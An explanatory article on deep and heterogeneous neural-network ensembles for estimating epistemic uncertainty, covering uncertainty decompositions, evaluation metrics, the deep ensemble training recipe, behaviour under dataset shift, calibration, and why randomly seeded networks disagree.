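# Deep ensembles and heterogeneous ensembles for estimating epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

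## Epistemic uncertainty and how an ensemble measures it

A neural network that classifies images outputs a probability for each class it has learned. An ensemble combines several such networks, trained separately for the same task, by averaging their probabilities into one prediction. Averaging tends to make the prediction more accurate, and engineers combined models this way long before deep learning. They also use disagreement between the networks (the ensemble's members) on an input as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

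The members of a deep ensemble share architecture, training settings and training data, and differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. The members of a heterogeneous ensemble differ in architecture, training settings, objective or training data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) make almost the same distinction in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* and call deep ensembles in this sense homogeneous. Deep ensembles became the usual choice, although heterogeneous ensembles often show more disagreement among their members and sometimes predict better. Whether the extra disagreement is useful depends on what disagreement measures.

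### Coins and dictionaries

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data or a better model, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the Swahili word "kichwa". A sensible person who speaks no Swahili would give even odds to whether the word means head or tail, just as they would to whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but the result of the flip stays uncertain until the coin lands.

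The difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data, which can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) trace epistemic uncertainty to two sources. Uncertainty about a model's parameters arises when data are scarce or training stops at a poor solution, and uncertainty about its form arises from the choice of architecture or missing input features. In their example, a model of a two-variable function had considerable epistemic uncertainty when trained on 50 points with only one variable as input. Adding the second variable reduced it substantially within the range of the training data, and doubling the sample to 100 points reduced it further. Both sources matter for ensembles because a deep ensemble keeps the architecture fixed, while a heterogeneous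 one can vary it.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured but separate cleanly when a second is added. Adding the second feature turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which a learner could resolve. The two terms therefore have a definite meaning only for a fixed choice of inputs, possible outputs and family of models.

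### Why one network's confidence is not enough

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. People naturally read the largest probability as the network's confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains what this number can and cannot capture. A network trained on handwritten digits can learn to give middling probabilities to a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, because its training data contains such overlaps. But when the network is given a photograph of clothing, it must still divide its probability among the ten digits, and it was not trained to divide it evenly.

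Neural networks make confident mistakes on ordinary inputs too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier EfficientNet wrongly labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%.

A single probability per class doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports it, even when the prediction is cautious. For example, the probability of heads is 0.5 for a coin known to be fair. It is also 0.5 for a coin of unknown bias if every bias is equally plausible, because the possible biases average to 0.5.

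Softmax confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues report that it separated familiar from foreign inputs with scores of 75% to 99% on standard benchmarks, where guessing scores 50%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to the way a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. A foreign image tends to trigger those features weakly or in odd combinations, which often places it near a boundary between classes, where confidence is low. This helpful side effect of training fails whenever a foreign image happens to contain the features of a training class.

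### From disagreement to a number

Each network in an ensemble outputs its own class probabilities, and the spread among these outputs provides information that a single network's output lacks. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, contrasts two extreme cases that have the same averaged prediction. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every member gives all classes equal probability, and epistemic if every member gives one class all the probability but the members are split equally among the classes.

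Entropy makes the contrast exact. The entropy of a prediction $p$ over classes $c$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

It is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even one, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For an ensemble of $M$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which researchers read as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$, which they read as epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn about the label, on average, from being told which member's probabilities to use. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities.

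The table shows an example with two classes and five ensemble members. It lists each member's probability for class one and the variance among members' probabilities, summed over both classes.

| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Remainder | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.256 |
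| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

All three ensembles have an average prediction of 0.5, so they have the same total entropy of 0.693 nats. When all five members predict 0.5, their average entropy equals the total, so disagreement is zero. In the next row, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of only 0.325 nats, which lowers the members' average entropy to 0.399 nats and leaves 0.294 nats of disagreement.

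The last row shows a weakness of this measure. As before, two members favour class one and two favour class two, but the remainder is almost zero because each preference is slight. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports the general criticism that mutual information stays low when members give diffuse but distinct predictions. It also describes replacements that compare members in pairs. The most sensitive of these can grow without limit when one member gives a class a probability near zero, so greater sensitivity can come with less stability.

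Uncertainty can be split in a similar way using variance. Abe and colleagues show that if the uncertainty of a prediction is measured by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance among them. For the second row of the table, this gives 0.5 = 0.244 + 0.256. When the networks predict a quantity rather than a class, each member can output a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is then the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. If two members predict that a bearing will last 110 and 130 weeks, each with a standard deviation of 6 weeks, the aleatoric part is 36, the epistemic part is 100 and the total variance is 136.

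These equations hold for any set of predictions. Treating the remainder as epistemic uncertainty is an interpretation, which is exact only if the members represent, in the right proportions, all the models that the data leave plausible. Researchers dispute how far deep ensembles meet that condition. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that deep ensembles capture the portion of epistemic uncertainty due to randomness in training, and Abe and colleagues advise caution in using ensembles to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

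### What the usual tests can show

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose checking disagreement scores against the regret, which is the expected loss of a network's prediction at one input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction there. Mutual information and variance both estimate the regret, each under its own loss. But computing the regret requires the true label probabilities at that input, and ordinary real datasets have only one label per input. Researchers therefore have no ground truth for epistemic uncertainty on these datasets, and they measure other quantities instead.

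The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives an NLL of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.1 gives 2.303, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster gets the lowest average only by stating the true probabilities.

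Neither score separates loss due to ignorance from loss due to noise. Even a perfect forecaster of a fair coin has an NLL of 0.693 on every toss. If two networks are compared on the same test inputs, the noise is common to both, so the difference in their expected loss is the difference in their regret. This comparison shows which network has more reducible error overall, but not whether either network's uncertainty was high on the inputs where the error arose.

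Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. A network can also have an ECE of zero when its predictions are uninformative, as when it always answers 0.5 for two equally common classes. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to behaviour under dataset shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

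Researchers usually compute NLL, Brier score and ECE from the averaged prediction, so these metrics also miss disagreement between ensemble members. All three ensembles in the table average to 0.5 and would receive identical scores, although their disagreement ranges from 0 to 0.294 nats.

Out-of-distribution detection tests the uncertainty score directly. The experimenter mixes familiar test inputs with inputs of a kind absent from the training data, and checks whether the unfamiliar ones get higher scores. Experimenters usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

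However, an input being foreign is different from the network being uncertain about it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares some feature that separates the two. Familiar inputs can also produce high uncertainty. ImageNet pictures that contain several objects do so, and uncertainty scores told them from foreign pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as familiar data accumulate, even though foreign inputs still exist. In their demonstration, a small probabilistic classifier on top of a trained network became worse at detecting foreign inputs as its training set grew. The argument is strongest for a model like that one, whose weights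 the data can determine. A large network may fit the same data in many ways that still differ on foreign inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, by how well each method's score identified regret and by how well it detected foreign inputs. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and treated the annotators' votes as the true probabilities. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not. Chance does not explain this, since two regret rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.93. The correlations were higher on a dataset of faces with age estimates, at 0.64 and 0.47, so the gap depends on the data. The votes only approximate the true probabilities, and the researchers tested only one architecture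 on each dataset. Still, a good AUROC is evidence that a method flags foreign inputs, but only weak evidence that its score is high where the network's error is reducible.

A test that lets the network abstain on its most uncertain inputs did much better on CIFAR-10H, where its ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret. But on those photographs, total error and reducible error are high on nearly the same inputs. On one set of tree images where this isn't true, the correlation fell to 0.25.

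### Why members must be strong and different

The Brier score has a property that ties disagreement to accuracy. For one input, write $t$ for the truth and split each member's error into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's distance from the truth:

$$p_m - t = (p_m - \bar p) + (\bar p - t).$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears, because the deviations $p_m - \bar p$ average to zero by definition. What remains, after rearranging, is

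$$\underbrace{\lVert \bar p - t\rVert^2}_{\text{ensemble loss}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - t\rVert^2}_{\text{average member loss}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{variance among members}} .$$

The main text of Abe and colleagues prints this identity with the sign of the variance reversed; their appendix arrives at the correct form.

If class one is true, the earlier members at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 have Brier scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 1.62 and 1.62, which average 0.756. Subtracting the variance of 0.256 gives 0.5, the score of the averaged prediction. Five identical members with a loss of 0.756 each would have made an ensemble with the same loss, so disagreement lowered the loss by 0.256. But five members that all predicted 0.5 would also have scored 0.5 without disagreeing, because their average loss would have been lower by the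 same 0.256.

Disagreement lowers an ensemble's loss when competent members make their mistakes on different inputs. For example, if five members each give the true class a probability of 0.9 on four of five inputs and 0.1 on the other, every member's average loss is 0.34. The ensemble's loss is also 0.34 if all five members fail on the same input, but it drops to 0.135 if each fails on a different one, because the average prediction for the true class is then 0.74 on every input.

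The identity guarantees that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as in the earlier example, where two members scored 0.02 and the ensemble scored 0.5. A similar inequality holds for NLL, but the size of the gain then depends on the true class.

Gillis and Trappenberg point out that more disagreement is always better only while the members' own errors stay fixed, and measures that increase disagreement often change those errors as well. A member with a new architecture may make different mistakes from the others, but also more of them. Adding it improves the ensemble's Brier score only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average member's loss.

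## The deep ensemble method, step by step

Hansen and Salamon showed in 1990 that ensembles of neural networks outperform their individual members. For the next 25 years, engineers combined networks mainly to improve accuracy, for example in image-recognition contests. Researchers who wanted uncertainty estimates usually turned to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a realistic network, and the approximations required large changes to training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using an ensemble of ordinary networks instead. Their paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, published in 2017, describes the method that most people now call a deep ensemble.

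### Training the members

The recipe starts with the loss that each network minimizes, which should be a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a number to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. Write $L(p,q)$ for the expected loss from predicting $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. The rule is proper if

$$L(q,q) \le L(p,q) \quad\text{for every } p,$$

with equality only when $p = q$. NLL and the Brier score are both proper, because stating the true probabilities gives the lowest average loss. If an event has a probability of 0.7, for example, the expected NLL is 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.765 for a forecast of 0.9. Most classifiers already train on NLL under the name of cross-entropy, so this step changes nothing for them.

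It does change regression, where the network predicts a quantity. Such networks usually output one number and train on squared error, which leaves them no way to express uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add a second output, so that the network gives the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a normal distribution, and they train it on the NLL of that distribution:

$$-\ln p(y\mid x) = \frac{\ln \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

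The second term is large when the squared error is much larger than the predicted variance. The first term grows with the variance, so the network cannot keep the loss low by always predicting a huge variance. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to predict a variance roughly equal to the typical squared error for similar inputs.

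This works only if the noise in the training data varies enough for the network to learn the pattern. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, simulated pendulum experiments for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. They trained ten networks to infer the strength of gravity from a pendulum's length and ten timings. When the noise in the timings ranged from 1% to 5%, the ensemble gave every pendulum about the same relative uncertainty. Its uncertainty began to follow the true noise level only when they widened the range to 1% to 10%. Calibration checks can miss this failure, because a constant uncertainty can be right on average.

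The next step is to train several networks, five by default, each with its own random seed. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel. Each is trained on the whole dataset, because using a random resample of the data for each network (bagging) made the results worse.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also describe an optional step, adversarial training. It raises or lowers each feature of a training input by 1% of that feature's range, whichever increases the loss, and trains the network on both the altered input and the original. This encourages similar predictions for nearby inputs. Adversarial training improved results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks.

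### Combining their predictions

All members count equally in the average. For regression, averaging the members' distributions gives a mixture of normal distributions, which can have several peaks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 .$$

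Suppose three members predict means of 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 12. The average of the squared means is 146.67, so the combined variance is 1 + 146.67 − 144 = 3.67. The aleatoric part is 1, and the epistemic part, the variance of the means, is 2.67.

A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and measure uncertainty only by the variance of their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on a dataset of songs' release years. Their 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the test values. The shortcut ignores noise in the data, which can put the true value far from the networks' predictions even when those predictions are close together.

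### What the 2017 experiments found

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured how results on ImageNet changed with the number of ensemble members. Their measures included top-1 error, the share of images for which the class predicted as most probable is wrong.

| Members | Top-1 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five members gave about 88% of the improvement that ten gave, on both measures. The researchers lacked the computing power to run any rival method on ImageNet, so these results show the value of adding members but not how ensembles compare with alternatives.

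On smaller datasets, the main competing method was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't depend on particular combinations of them. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, keeps dropping units after training, runs the same input through the network many times and treats the varying outputs as the predictions of an ensemble. It needs only one training run, but Gillis and Trappenberg note that the resulting networks are highly correlated, and that the dropout rate controls both the strength of regularization and the size of the estimated uncertainty.

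The regression comparison covered ten standard datasets, most with twenty different splits into training and test data. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, and each ensemble had five members. The figures for Monte Carlo dropout came from the paper that introduced the method. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted means and the NLL of the full predicted distributions for five of the datasets. Lower is better for both, and NLL can be negative when the outcome is continuous.

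| Dataset | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, one network with variance output | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

The ensemble had a better NLL than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten datasets. It also had a worse RMSE on eight of the ten, though the error ranges overlapped for six of those eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the worse RMSE to training on NLL instead of squared error. The energy dataset is consistent with this explanation, since training on squared error lowered the ensemble's RMSE from 2.09 to 1.61, but on the yacht dataset the same change raised it from 1.58 to 2.78.

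The table also shows that most of the gain in NLL came from the learned variance rather than from averaging. On the naval data, a single network with a variance output did as well as an ensemble of five. On the energy data, a single network achieved more than half of the ensemble's improvement over dropout.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed them letters, for which no digit is the right answer. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its averaged prediction on the letters rose, much faster than when they added more passes of Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave near-certain predictions for some letters. When they mixed digits and letters and kept only the confident predictions, the ensemble was more accurate than dropout. Entropy measures total uncertainty, so its rise does not isolate the epistemic part. The researchers also measured disagreement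 between the networks. It was lowest for the letter I, which looks like a 1, and higher for letters that look unlike any digit.

### Performance under dataset shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether uncertainty estimates stay reliable as inputs drift away from the training data. The reputation of deep ensembles rests partly on this benchmark. For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each to the test sets of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, several approximate Bayesian methods and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. A number above one makes the probabilities less extreme without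 changing the predicted class.

The table gives medians over the distorted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

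Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased, but the ensembles degraded least. Their advantage in ECE appeared mainly under heavy distortion. Across the CIFAR-10 distortions, the upper quartile of ECE was 0.110 for the ensemble, 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a temperature chosen on familiar data, and it doesn't adjust that temperature when the inputs change.

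Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble performed better simply because it was bigger. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium to heavy distortion. They also found that five members gave most of the benefit, although adding more, up to 50, still helped.

Other methods sometimes beat the ensembles under heavy shift. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference had the best Brier score by a wide margin under heavy shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on normal digits. However, it was hard to get working on larger problems, and the ranking on MNIST did not carry over to other datasets. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the researchers simulated shift by randomly replacing the values of categorical features. Ensembles had the best Brier score with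 up to 60% of the values replaced, and dropout was better beyond that.

Ensembles could be badly overconfident even where they outperformed other methods. In a test on DNA sequences, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble did best, but of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were correct. Caldeira and Nord found a similar problem in regression. When they tested pendulums far outside the training range, none of their methods, including ensembles, raised its uncertainty enough.

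### How much of the lead is calibration?

Researchers still judge other methods against deep ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg call the "de facto gold standard" in their 2026 survey. They add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. They cite a 2020 finding by Ashukha and colleagues that common tests on familiar data overstate the gains from ensembling unless the experimenter controls for calibration.

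In Ovadia and colleagues' results on distorted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling removed almost nine-tenths of the gap in median ECE between one network and the ensemble, but only about a quarter of the gap in Brier score. On ImageNet it removed about four-tenths of the ECE gap and a tenth of the Brier score gap. The Brier score also depends on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling one network's confidence can do little to improve that.

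Averaging affects calibration in a predictable way. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show that an ensemble is less confident than its members, which helps if the members are overconfident and hurts if they are not. For two classes, with $y$ equal to 1 or 0 and $p$ the predicted probability of 1, they define

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right].$$

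The first term is the squared error that the forecaster makes, and the second is the squared error that its own probabilities imply. The difference is zero for a calibrated forecaster, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights, their result for the average prediction can be written as

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{DC}(p_m) - \mathbb{E}[V],$$

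where $V$ is the variance among the members, summed over both classes. This is the same variance that lowers the ensemble's Brier score. If every member is calibrated and they disagree at all, the ensemble must be underconfident.

For example, suppose two forecasters predict an event that happens half the time. Each says either 80% or 20%, each is calibrated, and their errors are independent. When both say 80%, their average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. The true probability is higher than the average because the two forecasts are separate pieces of evidence for the event.

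Rahaman and Thiery found this problem in practice with mixup, a popular training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident, and ensembling them typically made calibration worse. To fix this, they average the predictions first and then apply temperature scaling to the average. In experiments with small training sets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, also attributes its ensembles' underconfidence to averaging and reports that temperature scaling corrected it.

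The same reasoning applies to other settings, which engineers usually choose for a single network and then reuse for every member. The best member for an ensemble may not be the best network on its own. Sollich and Krogh argued in 1995 that members should overfit slightly, because the extra disagreement can outweigh their extra error. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared tuning each network alone with tuning the ensemble as a whole on image, graph, table and text classification. They tuned the temperature, the moment to stop training and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Tuning the whole ensemble generally matched or improved the results. The benefit was clearest for the temperature and the stopping time, which take little extra computation to tune jointly. Joint tuning of weight decay had more mixed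 results and requires training a full ensemble for every value.

Another drawback of joint tuning is that it needs held-out data that no member has trained on. Members tuned separately can each hold out a different part of the data, which makes them more diverse. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which the held-out parts partly overlap, so that several members, though not all, can be evaluated together on each example.

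*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) compares a ten-member ensemble with a form of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its own dropout rates, using networks trained on 85 simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The dropout network's uncertainty band contained the true movement of a tracked point at every time step in all five test crashes. Chavare reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and questions whether ensembles should be the default. But the ensemble members had no variance output, so the ensemble's band reflected only the spread of their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found this shortcut to be severely overconfident, so the test is weak evidence about their full method.

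### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

For regression, researchers also disagree about what to average. Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, compare averaging the members' probabilities with averaging their quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a forecast's probability lies. Averaging quantiles means averaging the members' values for each share, such as 10% or 50%.

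Averaging the members' quantiles instead of their probabilities can give a much smaller variance. If the members predict normal distributions, averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with their average mean and average standard deviation. In the earlier example, with means of 10, 12 and 14 and variances of 1, the result has a mean of 12 and a variance of 1. Averaging the probabilities gives the same mean but a variance of 3.67. Quantile averaging leaves the members' disagreement about the mean out of the combined variance, so anyone who wants the epistemic part must compute it separately.

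Leaving the disagreement between members out of the ensemble's variance can produce a better forecast. If a member is calibrated, its predicted variance already covers its whole error, including the part caused by its random initialization. Averaging the members' means reduces that part, so adding the disagreement makes the forecast's variance too large.

Schulz and colleagues tested both rules on twelve datasets, with three kinds of network output and seven ways of producing an ensemble. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for predicted quantities. Averaging probabilities tended to be better when the members were overconfident, as networks trained on little data often are. Averaging quantiles was better when the members were calibrated or underconfident, and was more often the better rule on larger datasets. Shifting and rescaling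 the averaged quantiles, using corrections fitted to held-out data, often improved the forecasts further.

Under either rule, two members gave about half of the improvement available from ensembling, and eight gave about 90%. Schulz and colleagues recommend using ten members. Of the seven kinds of ensemble, those whose members differed only in their random starts generally seemed to do best, although the study did not compare the kinds systematically.

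This case for averaging quantiles assumes that the members share a model and training data, so that their forecasts differ only by chance. If members with different architectures or inputs predict 10 and 14, each value may be a distinct possibility. Averaging probabilities can keep both peaks, whereas averaging quantiles would produce a single peak at 12, a value to which neither member assigns a high probability.

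## How random starts and data order make networks disagree

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, but they learn different functions because the training loss has many good solutions. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, which determine which solution a run reaches. Solutions that fit the training data equally well can still give different predictions for new inputs. In some kinds of network, however, the predictions hardly differ, and the ensemble is then of little use for measuring uncertainty.

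### Many solutions to one training problem

The usual losses for linear models are convex, or bowl-shaped, so a run with a suitable learning rate (the size of the training steps) reaches the same lowest point from any start. In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021), pairs of linear models reached almost the same weights even when they started differently and received the data in very different orders. With a single nonlinear unit in the model, some pairs with different starting weights ended with weights of opposite signs. The researchers never saw this in pairs with the same starting weights, however heavily they shuffled the data.

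In a deep network, almost any difference between two runs can grow, because each training step depends on the weights from the previous step. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run, they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 31% and the other 41%. Both finished at about 90%. Over many such runs, the final performance varied roughly as much as when all the starting weights differed.

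*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes the first phase of training as chaotic. Extremely small changes in this phase reliably send otherwise identical runs towards different minima, but the effect fades quickly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline, with accuracy varying almost as much between runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data as between runs that differed from the start. This slower decline was in the spread of test accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues measured how far apart the networks ended up in their weights and internal activations.

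Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. We therefore have to compare the predictions from different runs to find out whether their solutions differ in ways that matter for uncertainty.

### Distance in weights and distance in predictions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained three convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also counted the test images on which the two networks predicted different classes.

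Snapshots from different moments of one training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from different random starts had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more. No pair of starts led to noticeably more similar predictions than any other.

The researchers then tested whether one could get the same variety more cheaply by sampling networks around a single solution, as many approximate Bayesian methods do. They tried four ways of sampling:

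- moving from the trained weights in random directions;
- applying dropout to the trained network;
- drawing each weight separately from a normal distribution fitted to the last part of the run;
- drawing the weights from a similar distribution that kept their main correlations.

Some of these samples had weights far from the original network's but made similar predictions. Samples even further away disagreed with it more but were less accurate.

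To judge that trade-off, Fort and colleagues calculated how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. With accuracies $a$ and $a'$ and $C$ classes, the share of inputs on which they disagree is

$$d = a(1-a') + a'(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a')\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The first two terms cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the last covers inputs on which they make different mistakes. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, $d$ is 18.9%. At the other extreme, a sample might be the original network with some of its predicted labels changed at random. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, it would disagree with the original on 11.3% of inputs, and all of that disagreement would come from the random changes. Networks from separate runs disagreed less than they would with independent errors, but they gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than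 any of the four sampling methods. The gap widened on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

The networks also disagreed strongly on inputs unlike their training data. The researchers took networks trained on CIFAR-10, showed them photographs of house numbers, and measured the divergence among their predictions. This divergence is the mutual information from the first section, except that the printed formula sums the members' contributions instead of averaging them, so only the ratios between values matter here.

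| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with main correlations | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution, each weight separate | 0.034 |

Gillis and Trappenberg still give this explanation for why deep ensembles outperform Bayesian methods that explore only one solution. They describe the solutions as separate basins with high-loss barriers between them. The loss does rise steeply halfway along a straight line between two trained networks. But earlier work had found low-loss curved paths between solutions, and Fort and colleagues reproduced them. Accuracy hardly changed along such a path, while the predictions changed a great deal. So two runs can disagree without any unavoidable barrier between them, as long as the low-loss region contains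 many different functions.

### Starting weights or data order

A seed normally fixes both the starting weights and the data order. Summers and Dinneen varied these and other sources of randomness one at a time, training 100 networks for each row of this table.

| What differed between runs | Pairs' disagreement on test images | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
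| Data order | 10.6% | 1.81 points |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 10.7% | 1.83 points |
| Tiny variations in the graphics card's arithmetic | 10.5% | 1.76 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 points |

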